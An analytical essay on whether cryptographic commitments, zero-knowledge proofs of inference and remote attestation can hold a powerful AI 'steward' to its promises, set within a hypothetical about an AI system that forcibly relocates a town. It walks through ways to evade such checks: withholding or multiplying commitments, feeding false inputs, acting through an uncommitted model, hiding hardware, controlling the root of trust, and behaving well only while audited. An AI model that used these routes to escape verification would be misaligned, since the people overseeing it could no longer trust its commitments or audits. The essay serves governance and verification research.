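# Tamper-evident AI commitments and the power to respond to a breach

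## Background: written promises, tamper-evidence and enforcement

A tamper-evident commitment is a promise backed by technical records designed to show outsiders when the party that made the promise has broken it or interfered with the records. Engineers developed the tools for banks, governments and websites. An AI system that holds great power, or the people who run it, could use the same tools to back a promise to respect human rights. The value of such a promise depends partly on the quality of the records and partly on what anyone can do once they show a breach.

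Suppose that an AI system far more capable than any human governs a region under stated limits. Call it the steward. It controls nearly all industry and force, including the power grid, the farms, and the machines that do the work of police and soldiers. The steward has published a promise to the residents of one town that it will never move them against their will. A chip inside each of its machines reports which software the machine has loaded, and every order the steward gives goes into a public log. The steward then orders its machines to move the residents anyway, and they do. Within minutes, the residents and anyone else who looks have proof that the steward broke its promise.

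The residents could take the proof to a court, but the machines that carry out the court's rulings belong to the steward. They could send it to the neighbouring towns, which may sympathise but also eat food from the steward's farms. The steward might turn the trucks around because it cares what people think of it, or because it gave the order in error. The town can get its homes back only if the steward has some reason to relent or there is an enforcer, a party able to stop, reverse or penalise the breach against the steward's will. The same is true if a company or a government directs the steward, in which case the people directing it are the promisor, the party that made the promise and could break it.

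### Covenants and parchment

In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that people can rely on one another's promises only where some common power will punish whoever breaks them; "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His solution was for everyone to hand their strength to one person or assembly, the sovereign, who could then punish any of them. This makes promises between subjects enforceable, but not promises by the sovereign, as Hobbes knew. He held that the sovereign makes no covenant with its subjects. He added that if some subjects claimed the sovereign had broken such a covenant and others denied it, no judge would stand above them to decide, and the dispute would again be settled by force.

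Hobbes meant this as a reason to obey. He thought that attaching conditions to sovereignty would return people to the civil war they had set it up to escape. Someone who wants the conditions kept can find two separate problems in the same passage. Nobody can settle whether a breach took place, and nobody but the sovereign has the force to act on the answer. Better evidence helps with the first problem. On the second, Hobbes wrote that no fixed number of allies makes a group secure, because security depends on how their strength compares with that of the enemy they fear. In the town, ten thousand residents with proof are therefore no more secure than ten if the steward is stronger than either group.

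In *The Federalist 48* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays supporting the proposed US Constitution, James Madison argued that it would not be enough to mark out the limits of the legislature, executive and courts precisely and "to trust to these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". A parchment barrier has come to mean a written limit on power that nothing but the text upholds. Virginia's constitution had expressly separated the three branches, but Madison quoted Thomas Jefferson, the state's former governor, on how the legislature had come to hold all three powers anyway. Judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their living, and some of them for their posts, so they were unlikely to resist. If they did, the legislature could turn its decision into a law that bound them.

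Madison's other case, Pennsylvania, is closer to the town because somebody there produced the evidence. The state had set up a council of censors to inquire whether the branches of government had kept to the constitution, and when it met in 1783 and 1784 it found many breaches. The legislature had passed a great number of laws without first printing the bills for the public to consider, violated the right to trial by jury, and varied judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed. Both factions on the council accepted most of the facts.

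*The Federalist 50* (1788) reports that the council's decisions had no effect on practice that the writer had heard of. In one dispute, the sitting legislature apparently rejected the council's reading of the constitution and won. The essay concludes that the council had shown "the existence of the disease; and by its example, the inefficacy of the remedy". Madison and Alexander Hamilton both claimed the essay, but modern editors credit it to Madison.

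The council was a poor test in some ways, and Madison admitted that one experiment in unusual circumstances might not settle the matter. Some of the censors had sponsored the measures under review, and fourteen had sat in the assembly. They voted in two fixed blocs on nearly everything, and Madison suspected that several of their rulings were wrong. The council failed partly because its members had little credibility as judges. A neutral, checkable record might have fixed that, but it would not have given the council any means to make the legislature comply.

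In *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay Hamilton also claimed, Madison proposed structuring the government so that each branch would have "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments of the others". A court, for example, can't be relied on to stop an unlawful order unless it has both the power to block the order and a reason to risk doing so.

The "parchment barriers" Madison discussed in 1788 were written limits between branches of government, while the steward's promise concerns the rights of the people it governs. His later essay, Federalist No. 51, covers that case too. Madison saw two ways to protect a minority from a hostile majority. Society can contain so many different interests that an oppressive coalition rarely forms, or it can submit to a will independent of itself, such as a hereditary king. He called the second "a precarious security" because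 a power independent of society may side with the majority or turn on everybody. The steward is also independent in this sense. Madison allowed that no controls would be necessary "if angels were to govern men". Whether an AI system could ever qualify for that exception is an open question, and the townspeople can't answer it by reading the steward's promise.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, makes the same complaint about the AI industry. It examines the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The constitution tells Claude to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including by Anthropic, but Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it. The essay asks whether an alarming finding by independent auditors would have automatic consequences "or just recommendations Anthropic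 can ignore." It proposes an outside board with power to delay a release by 90 days or, failing that, a board that could at least raise a public alarm. The weaker board resembles the town's log, but it would still have some value in 2026 because courts, regulators and competitors could respond to the alarm. The essay is concerned with a developer whose systems have become capable enough to get around all of them.

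### What cryptography adds

Madison thought the legislature was dangerous partly because its powers were broad and hard to delimit, which let it hide its encroachments under "complicated and indirect measures". The executive and the courts had clearer limits, so he thought their attempts to overreach "would immediately betray and defeat themselves". He treated exposure and defeat as the same thing because the legislature, the strongest branch in his system, was ready to push back.

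Cryptographic evidence could expose overreach even by the strongest party, without a seven-year wait for a review or a panel of former assemblymen. A resident with an ordinary laptop can repeat the check and get the same answer as the steward's most powerful computer. This seems to solve the old problem by giving the weaker side leverage over the stronger without having to trust it or match its strength. Most of the methods rely on two tools.

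A hash function turns any file, however long, into a short string of fixed length that works as the file's fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the string is 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Two different files with the same fingerprint must exist, since there are more possible files than fingerprints, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair, or to construct a second file that matches the fingerprint of a given one. If the residents wrote down the fingerprint of the steward's promise on the day it appeared, the steward cannot later swap in a version with an extra exception and claim that the exception was always there, because the new version's fingerprint will not match the one they wrote down.

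A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a particular secret. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. It uses the private key and the message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message, and nobody without the private key can feasibly make one that passes. When the order to move the town carries the steward's signature, the residents can show it to strangers who have no reason to believe them. The check establishes that someone with the private key signed those words, but not that the words are true or that the key wasn't stolen.

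### Evident, resistant, responsive

Cryptographic keys are stored in physical devices, which people can open. Hardware engineers therefore distinguish several ways a device can deal with an intruder. *Physical Security Attacks & Defenses* (Weingart, 1999), a talk from IBM's research laboratory, gives everyday examples. A tamper-resistant device makes interference difficult through heavy materials, awkward construction or a tough coating over the chip. A tamper-evident device lets the intruder in but leaves a trace, such as a torn holographic seal or paint that has bled. A tamper-responsive device detects the attack with membranes or sensors and responds automatically, usually by erasing its secret keys ("zeroization").

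FIPS 140, the American government's standard for such equipment, ranks these properties in four levels of security. The current edition, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), from the federal standards agency NIST, leaves the detailed requirements to an international standard, but the 2001 edition describes the levels in its own text. Level 1 requires no physical protection beyond production-grade parts. Level 2 requires tamper-evidence, in the form of seals or coatings that an intruder must visibly break to reach the keys. Level 3 adds strong enclosures and circuitry that erases the keys if someone opens a cover. Level 4 extends the protection to the whole device, so that drilling in from any side should trigger the erasure. The 2001 edition is being phased out, and under the timetable in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, its remaining certificates were due to move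 to a historical list in September 2026.

NIST cautions that a certificate of conformance does not guarantee that a device is secure. The aim is to make the effort and expense of an attack exceed the possible gain. Whether they do depends heavily on who is attacking and how long they have alone with the device. *Tamper Resistance*, a paper on attacks against security hardware, describes a module used by banks that a service engineer could defeat over two visits, by disabling the protective circuit on the first and taking the keys on the second. Banks tolerated the weakness because they kept the modules in a watched computer room and controlled the visits. Pay-television cards were much more vulnerable because an attacker could take any number of them home. The steward's hardware is more like the cards. Unless outsiders keep physical possession of some of it, the steward has unlimited time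 alone with every machine, and it has better engineers than anyone else.

The steward can also break its promise without tampering with the device. It can order the town moved and let the log record the order, leaving every seal intact. The seals give people reason to trust the log, which shows the breach. But even a Level 4 device that worked perfectly would respond only to an attack on itself, by wiping its keys, so it would not stop the trucks. Engineers can wire a device to do more, such as cut off something the promisor needs, but someone must first have put that thing beyond the promisor's reach.

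### From breach to remedy

For the residents to get their homes back after the steward breaks its promise, someone must detect the breach, attribute it to the steward, convince others, decide on a response, and act.

A breach is easy to detect when trucks arrive in the square. It would be harder to detect if the steward let the water supply decay until people left, seemingly by choice. A log of orders helps in that case because the residents can look for the instruction that closed the pumping station.

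They must then establish who was responsible for the breach. The steward might blame a faulty machine, or a forger who wanted to discredit it. The steward's signature on the order rules out most such explanations, though the steward could still claim that someone had stolen the key.

The residents already know about the breach, but the people who might help them were not there and need to be convinced. A city a thousand kilometres away has only what the residents send. If the proof is publicly verifiable, meaning that outsiders as well as victims can check it, the city can verify the signature itself rather than take the town's word.

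Somebody then has to decide whether the event counts as a breach and how to respond, and cryptography helps much less with these decisions. The steward may accept every recorded fact but argue that a flood was coming, or that the residents agreed to be moved in emergencies when they accepted its protection. People have to interpret the phrase "against their will". Pennsylvania's censors agreed on most of the facts and still split into two parties over nearly every question before them.

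Finally, someone has to act within the response window, the period between the detection of a breach and the point after which nobody can undo it. Madison objected to periodic reviews partly because abuses would often have done their damage before the remedy came. With instant proof, the window opens as soon as the breach occurs, but the promisor may control when it closes. If the steward's machines begin demolishing the empty houses at noon, a neighbouring city that needs until evening to check the signatures, vote to help and find vehicles will arrive too late to save them.

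## Cryptographic commitments: what they bind and what they leave free

When a promise is public, the residents can hold the steward to its wording by keeping the fingerprint. A steward with a fair reason to keep the content secret for a while can instead publish a cryptographic commitment, a value that fixes the message in advance without revealing it.

Suppose power may run short this winter, and the steward has to choose which of nine districts will lose it first. It decides in January but doesn't want to announce the choice, because businesses would start leaving that district. The town's residents live in district 5, and they worry that if they criticise the steward in February, it will cut them off in March and claim it had planned to all along.

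### How a hash commitment works

The steward chooses district 3 and draws a long random number. It joins the two into one string, hashes it with a function such as SHA-256, and publishes the resulting fingerprint in January. In March it reveals the district and the random number, which is called opening the commitment. Anyone can then join the two again, hash them and compare the result with the January fingerprint. If they match, the steward had already written down district 3 in January.

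The scheme needs two properties. Hiding means nobody can work out the message from the published value. Binding means the steward can't later reveal a different message that also passes the check.

The random number keeps the digit hidden. Without it, a resident could hash each digit from 1 to 9 and see which one gives the published fingerprint. With a random number of 256 bits, the resident would have to try about 10<sup>77</sup> strings for each district.

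A hash function small enough to work by hand shows how binding can fail. The function squares a number, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. The steward chooses district 3 and draws the random number 47, then joins the digits to make 347. The square of 347 is 120,409, which leaves a remainder of 32, so the steward publishes 32. The residents can't tell which district it chose, because every district has some two-digit random number that gives 32. But this also lets the steward cheat. In March it can claim that it chose district 5 and drew 41, because the square of 541 is 292,681, which also leaves 32.

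Pairs like this exist for SHA-256 too, but finding one by trial and error takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. A machine that made a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly ten trillion years.

The estimate assumes that the steward knows no shortcut, which is a lot to assume about a system that is better at mathematics than anyone who might check it. In other cryptographic schemes, only one message fits the published value, so the promisor can't switch messages however clever it is. However, a reader with unlimited computing power could find the message by trying every possibility. These schemes still suit the town, because the residents only have laptops and the steward is the one they need to bind. They work for short messages like a district number, but they can't shrink a large file to a short fingerprint, since a value that fits only one message has to be about as long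 as the message.

### What a promisor can commit to

A commitment can cover anything that can be stored in a file. The steward could commit to the text of its charter, although a few hundred printed copies would work at least as well for a public document. It could also commit to a decision rule, such as the formula that ranks the districts, and reveal the rule once the towns can no longer game it by exaggerating their needs.

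An AI developer could also commit to a model's weights, the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe such a commitment as a short fingerprint of the weights. The developer can later reveal the values at chosen positions and prove that they match the fingerprint, without handing over the rest. A common method is to hash the data in pieces, then hash groups of those hashes together repeatedly until one is left. The secrecy matters commercially because a developer that published its weights would give away its product.

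Committing to weights is most useful against a provider that shows auditors one model and gives users another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider that swaps a biased model for an unbiased one during an audit. If the auditors test the model behind a published commitment, and every later answer comes with proof that the same model produced it, anyone who checks the proofs will detect a swap. The provider therefore needs a way to prove which model produced an answer without revealing the weights.

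### Proving that an output came from the committed weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a checker that a statement is true while keeping the supporting information private. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen, 2023) lists three requirements. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the checker of a true statement. Soundness means a cheating prover can't convince the checker of a false one, except with negligible probability. Zero-knowledge means the checker learns no private information. Here the statement is that running the committed weights on a given input produces a given output.

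Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a long sum. Many provers therefore use a method called sumcheck, which lets someone check a sum without adding up all its terms. Take the expression 1 + 2x + 3xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four possible values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 11. To prove the total, the prover goes through these steps with the checker:

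1. The prover adds up the two cases of y and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 2 + 7x. The checker confirms that x = 0 and x = 1 give 2 and 9, which make 11.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The formula gives 37, so the prover now has to justify 37.
3. The prover puts x = 5 into the original expression and sends 11 + 15y. The checker confirms that y = 0 and y = 1 give 11 and 26, which make 37.
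4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 4, and gets 71. It then works out the original expression at x = 5 and y = 4, which is 1 + 10 + 60, and also gets 71.

A prover that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 2 + 8x. At x = 5 this gives 42 instead of 37, so the prover has to defend another false number in the next round, and eventually the checker computes the true value itself. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover can get away with a false formula in a round only if the checker picks the point where the lines cross. Real systems choose from a very large range of numbers, about 2<sup>124</sup> in one recent case.

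The method saves nothing on a sum of four terms, but a sum of 4,096 terms takes only 12 rounds, and each extra round doubles the number of terms it can handle. In a proof about a language model, the last step needs the value of an expression built from the weights, which the checker doesn't have. The prover supplies that value by opening the commitment at the random point, which ties the output to the committed weights. To keep the openings from revealing anything else, the prover masks them with fresh random values, as Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) do in *zkComposer*. The prover can also replace the checker's random choices with hashes of the messages so far. This makes the finished proof publicly verifiable, meaning that people who took no part in it can check it.

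These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. Sanjaya and colleagues measured an earlier system, zkGPT, on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), while running the model took less than a tenth of a second. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives 150 seconds per token for another system, zkPyTorch, on a model with 8 billion parameters.

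In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a prover for models of about 30 billion parameters. The table combines figures from *Sable* with those in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

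| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics processor | about 110 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | about 19 MB | about 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
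| Time to check on one processor core or thread | about 21 seconds | about 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | yes | no |

The two cost ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is cheaper. Both are still too high for a company to prove every chatbot reply, but cost would hardly matter to the steward. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, which is negligible for a decision as serious as an order to move a town.

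Other checks take less computation. Anchuri and colleagues have the provider commit to all the intermediate values of a computation and then open a few along randomly chosen paths, which takes milliseconds. This can catch a provider that substitutes a substantially different model, but it reveals some of the weights and gives less certainty. They recommend it partly for providers that face penalties if caught, but the steward may not face any.

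Even the compute-intensive proofs cover less than people might assume. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof by default checks only the token the model ranks most likely to come next. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser test. Both systems also prove a version of the model that does its arithmetic in whole numbers, because floating-point results can vary with the hardware and the order of operations. Sable's version picks the same next token as the usual version at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. A promisor that wants to prove its outputs therefore has to run the whole-number version.

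### Binding a text and binding conduct

"Commitment" has a different meaning in game theory. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver has committed to going straight, because she can no longer swerve. Leskelä uses the same example in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* to describe commitment mechanisms, which are ways to bind oneself credibly to future actions.

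The two meanings are easy to confuse. Suppose the steward publishes the fingerprint of its charter and announces that it has committed, with mathematics no computer can break, never to move the residents against their will. Each part of the announcement is defensible, because the steward did commit to a text, the text contains that promise, and nobody can find a second text with the same fingerprint. But the fingerprint only prevents the steward from passing off a different charter as the original. The steward could still move the residents, although a resident could reasonably conclude from the announcement that it couldn't.

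When the trucks arrive, the residents can hash the charter again and the fingerprint will still match. The steward has broken its promise but not its cryptographic commitment, because breaking the commitment would require producing a different text that passes the check. The commitment does stop the steward from quietly adding an exception. If it cares about being caught, having to break the promise openly is a real constraint.

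### Leskelä's ways to commit

Leskelä classifies the ways advanced AI systems might make credible commitments to one another. Her post mostly leaves out promises to humans, but the methods apply fairly well to the town.

The oldest idea in the field is transparency, in which AI systems read each other's code and see what the other will do. Published weights with proofs resemble this, but modern AI systems are huge trained networks, and knowing every number in one doesn't reveal how it will behave. Leskelä points out that nobody could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict its next action. Researchers have fully mapped the 302 neurons of the nematode *C. elegans*, but after years of work they still mostly don't understand it. The residents might know exactly which network governs them without knowing whether it will send the trucks. Auditors can learn something by testing the network,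 but their tests cover only the situations they thought of.

If the systems can't understand each other, they could jointly build a far more capable arbitrator to judge whether each of them means what it says. Leskelä worries about the resources this would take, since the arbitrator would have to keep growing to stay ahead. The town has a more basic problem, because it has no system more capable than the steward. Trust could also pass through a network. The town might rely on a neighbouring city's AI system that shares parts of its design with the steward and can understand it better than humans can. The neighbour would need a capable system and a reason to report its findings honestly.

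These methods help others predict what an AI system will do. A good prediction is useful before the town accepts the steward's protection, while the town can still refuse. Afterwards, the residents may be able to predict the breach but have no way to stop it.

Other methods change what the promisor can do or what it loses by breaching. A simple automatic device can be easier to trust than the mind that built it because outsiders can see how it works. But Leskelä notes that simple devices can't represent most interesting agreements, and that a clever promisor can arrange its surroundings so that the device never matters. A promisor can also hand a decision to an agent with different goals. For example, the steward could train a smaller system to refuse, with outsiders watching, and then give it all decisions about moving people. This works only if the steward can't take those decisions back.

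The last method is repetition, where a promisor keeps its word because it wants others to deal with it again or fears that they will punish it. Leskelä considers this unreliable when the stakes rise over time. Almost any AI system would be honest while little is at stake, whatever it meant to do later, so its early record is weak evidence of how it will act when it could remove the other players altogether.

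### The gap between the check and the promise

Any scheme for verifying a promise relies on a direct test, such as comparing two cryptographic fingerprints, and on assumptions that must hold for a successful test to show that the promisor kept its word. Engineers can make the test very reliable, but the assumptions are harder to specify, and most ways of getting around a commitment exploit those assumptions.

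The FlashProve team wrote one of its verifiers in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that the verifier accepts only statements covered by the team's soundness theorem. According to Help Net Security, the team does not guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express what the team meant.

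Some schemes prove a statement that deliberately leaves room for error. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that check a random sample of the computation, so that companies can keep serving their models in the ordinary way. The proofs are meant to catch providers that save money by running something cheaper. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. This may be fine for a customer who wants the model they paid for, but it would be a poor way to check a command, since deleting a single word such as "not" can reverse its meaning.

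The steward can also refuse to open a commitment. If it says in March that it has lost the random number, nobody can recover the district from the fingerprint. The residents can treat the refusal as a confession, but they can't prove which district the steward committed to. Some protocols take a deposit that a party loses if it refuses to finish, which requires someone to hold the deposit. The steward could also publish nine commitments in January, one for each district and each in a different place, and in March open whichever suits it. To prevent this, the residents need a single agreed place where commitments count.

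Suppose instead that the steward opens its commitment properly, and the message reads "the district with the least need for power". The steward then decides that this is district 5. The fingerprint matches and the steward has followed the letter of its rule, but it still chose the outcome in March. A formula based on last year's meter readings would leave less room for choice, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that the steward applied it correctly. But the steward also runs the meters, so it could supply false readings. Song lists false information from outside tools among the things the proofs do not protect against. For example, someone could feed the committed model a false flood report and obtain a valid proof that it ordered an evacuation.

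The promisor can also act through a model it never committed to. As Song explains, a valid proof shows that the provider holds a record of a computation that fits the committed model, but it doesn't show which machine did what. The steward could have the committed model answer the residents' questions, with a valid proof attached to every reply, while a second model directs the trucks. The residents could insist that the trucks obey only orders that come with a proof, but they would then have to find out which software each truck is running.

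## Remote attestation: proving which software is running

The residents can't rely on a truck's own report of which software it is running, because the wrong software could report whatever the steward wanted. Remote attestation instead uses a hardware component that the truck's software can't control. The component signs a statement about which software the truck has loaded, and people far away can check the signature.

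### One attestation from start to finish

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe a common architecture for attestation, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The attester is the machine that has to prove something, in this case a truck. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party decides what to do on the strength of the result. Suppose a laboratory in a neighbouring city acts as the verifier and the town council is the relying party. A check then goes like this:

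1. When the truck switches on, a small program in read-only memory runs first. It hashes the next program, the bootloader, and stores the fingerprint before starting it. The bootloader does the same for the operating system, which does the same for the driving software. Since the fingerprint of each program is on file before the program runs, a dishonest program can't hide by altering its own record.
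2. The laboratory sends the truck a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has never used before.
3. A security chip in the truck signs the stored fingerprints together with the nonce, using a private key that should never leave the chip.
4. The laboratory checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the fingerprints match its reference values, which are the fingerprints of the software the town has approved.
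5. The laboratory signs a result and sends it to the council, which decides whether to open the town gate.

Without the nonce, the steward could save a good answer on Monday, change the software and send the same answer again on Friday. The laboratory can recognise a genuine chip because its maker, which the architecture calls the endorser, has signed a certificate for the chip's key.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried remote attestation on AI agents that answer messages online. They ran a safety filter inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware shields from all other software on the machine. The signed statement covered the filter's code and a hash of the user's message and the reply, so a user could confirm that this filter had handled the reply. Verification failed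 all 10 times the researchers changed a line of the filter and all 100 times they altered the signed statement or the reply. Signing took about 0.1 seconds and checking took 0.005 seconds, but running inside the enclave made the whole service about a third slower.

### What a valid result leaves open

The council shouldn't relax after a good result, because a matching fingerprint shows only that the truck loaded the software the town approved, not that the town was right to approve it. In the same experiment, the filter caught only 54% of the unsafe material in the test data, and a developer could study its public code to find ways past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

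Good software can also carry out a bad order. An ordinary driving program will go to any address, so a truck that delivered food yesterday could take residents away today, and its software would have the same fingerprint. To rule this out, the town would have to approve only software that won't carry passengers unless the town has signed the trip.

The nonce proves that the chip signed recently, but the fingerprints may date from when the truck started, days earlier. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state can also change immediately after it produces its evidence. In the safety filter experiment, the developer's agent loaded after the enclave had taken its measurement, so a flaw in the measured program could have let the agent bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of written instructions, which can't run as code.

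The most serious gap for the town is that an attestation covers only one machine. If a hundred trucks on the council's register all pass, the steward may still have forty more that the council has never heard of. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) deals with a similar problem between countries that agree not to train AI models above a certain size. It proposes tracking AI chips from the factory and having data centres account for the chips' time. For example, a data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 700,000 of them, the remaining 20,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that needs 50,000. But another 100 hidden chips would supply 72,000 more, enough for the run. The town would likewise need someone to count the trucks leaving the factory, because signatures can't show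 how many trucks exist.

### How AI companies and auditors use it

Apple relies on attestation for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company publishes the fingerprints of its server software in a public log and lets researchers inspect the software. A user's phone sends each request only to servers whose attested fingerprints match the log, encrypted so that no other server can read it.

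The design also includes protections against an attacker who gets hold of a server. Apple photographs the components in high resolution before sealing the machine, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the machine arrives at the data centre. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised machine.

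Most large AI models run on graphics processors, and NVIDIA's recent ones have a confidential computing mode that encrypts data moving in and out of the chip and attests to the chip's configuration. Estimates of how much this slows processing vary widely. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8% drop in the amount of text that NVIDIA's H100 could process. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that the H100 ran two models 17.7% and 21.1% faster with the protection off.

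*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential computing reduces performance on the newer B200 by 1 to 3% with well-tuned software, but by 30 to 40% with the software as it ships. The loss was 10 to 13% when training a model. The computation itself hardly slows down. The loss comes from encrypting commands and data as they travel between chips, which is why software settings matter so much. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which may benefit from low figures.

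*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) says that running large models entirely inside enclaves is impractical because enclaves are slow and have limited memory. That looks out of date for the B200, on which Asad and Grunseid served a model with 229 billion parameters with a slowdown of about 1.5%. But these benchmarks measure only speed. Asad and Grunseid assumed the security worked and did not time the attestation step, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot turned off, so nothing checked which software was allowed to start.

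Even the highest of these overheads is tiny compared with that of cryptographic proofs, because remote attestation relies on trusting a chip instead of checking the computation.

Customers still can't get attested answers from every leading model. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft offers a service with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions. Anthropic has published a design for a similar service, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents one.

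Attestation can also make an audit possible when a developer doesn't want to share its model's weights and the auditor doesn't want to share test questions that the developer could train the model to answer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system for this, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025). Each side checks the enclave's attestation and then sends it encrypted material. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed score with the fingerprints of the model and the test. When users later send questions to the model, a new attestation confirms that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

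The prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's ordinary processors and produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a graphics processor accounted for the rest, so hardware like the B200 should remove most of the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) still listed confidential evaluations at scale as a research priority and cited only a test on a small language model.

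*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends remote attestation to how a developer made a model. The system can attest, for example, that a model came from training a particular earlier model on a particular dataset. Large datasets don't fit in the enclave's protected memory, so the host could alter a record on disk after the enclave had measured it. The system therefore hashes each record together with its position as the program reads it, and combines the hashes into one fingerprint that doesn't depend on the reading order. Common operations took less than 11% longer than in an enclave without these measurements, but one analysis of a large dataset on disk took 577 minutes instead of 332.

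An attested audit would give the town better evidence than the steward's own account of its test results, but it would cover only how the model behaved during the test. If the model recognised the test and behaved well until it was over, the audit would produce a valid certificate of a misleading score.

### Who owns the root of trust

Every attestation depends on a component, called the root of trust, that the verifier has to trust without evidence from the machine. In the truck, the root of trust is the security chip and the program in read-only memory that takes the first measurement. The laboratory trusts both because it trusts the company that made them.

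That company has a lot of power over the result. Birkholz and colleagues note that anyone who compromises the process of putting keys into chips can forge evidence. The company could do the same by keeping a copy of a key or by certifying a key that isn't in any chip. It may also supply the reference values for its own firmware, as Intel and NVIDIA do in Chantasantitam and colleagues' system.

The power to revoke trust is more widely spread. When researchers find a flaw, the maker can withdraw its endorsement of the affected version. Verifiers can also reject that version themselves, since the attestation shows which version a machine is using. They can even stop accepting the maker's certificates altogether, but if there were only one maker, they could then not check any machine.

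In Apple's service, one company designs the chips, certifies their keys, and writes both the server software and the phone software that determines which servers to trust. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, praises parts of the design but concludes that attestation gives users "only limited guarantees" because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". The public log lets outsiders inspect the software Apple has approved, but they still have to trust Apple that a certified key belongs to a real, unaltered server.

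Apple later extended the service to Google's data centres, using hardware from Google, Intel and NVIDIA. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that components that could leak user data now need at least two roots of trust from independent companies, so one dishonest maker could not fake the evidence alone. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections when it announced the change, and it alone approves the software. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly repeat audits on hardware from several makers. This makes a score harder to fake, but it puts the secret weights and test questions into more enclaves, and a flaw in any one could expose both.

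In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the guarantees of leading confidential computing products. Intel and AMD say those products are not designed to stop such attacks. That may be reasonable for a customer whose cloud company guards the building, but the steward controls physical access to its own machines. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attesting AI workloads for regulators still requires research and development, and warns that if someone breaks a cryptographic method built into a chip, the owner has to replace the hardware.

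The steward may not need to attack anything if it runs the chip factory, because it can endorse its own chips. If it also runs the laboratory and reviews the software, a valid attestation shows only that the steward vouches for itself. The town would need chips from an independent maker, or chips that left the factory before the steward took it over. Birkholz and colleagues mention that owners can run their own endorser, which vouches only for devices kept on their premises. That would work for a computer in the town hall, but not for the trucks, which spend the night in the steward's garages.

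### Refusal as the built-in response

In this architecture, a relying party treats a machine as untrustworthy and withholds access until it receives a good result. Birkholz and colleagues describe a bank that won't transact with a system it can't verify and a health service that won't send it patient records. Apple's phones likewise won't send a user's request to a machine they can't verify. A machine that fails the check keeps running, but it doesn't get the money or the data.

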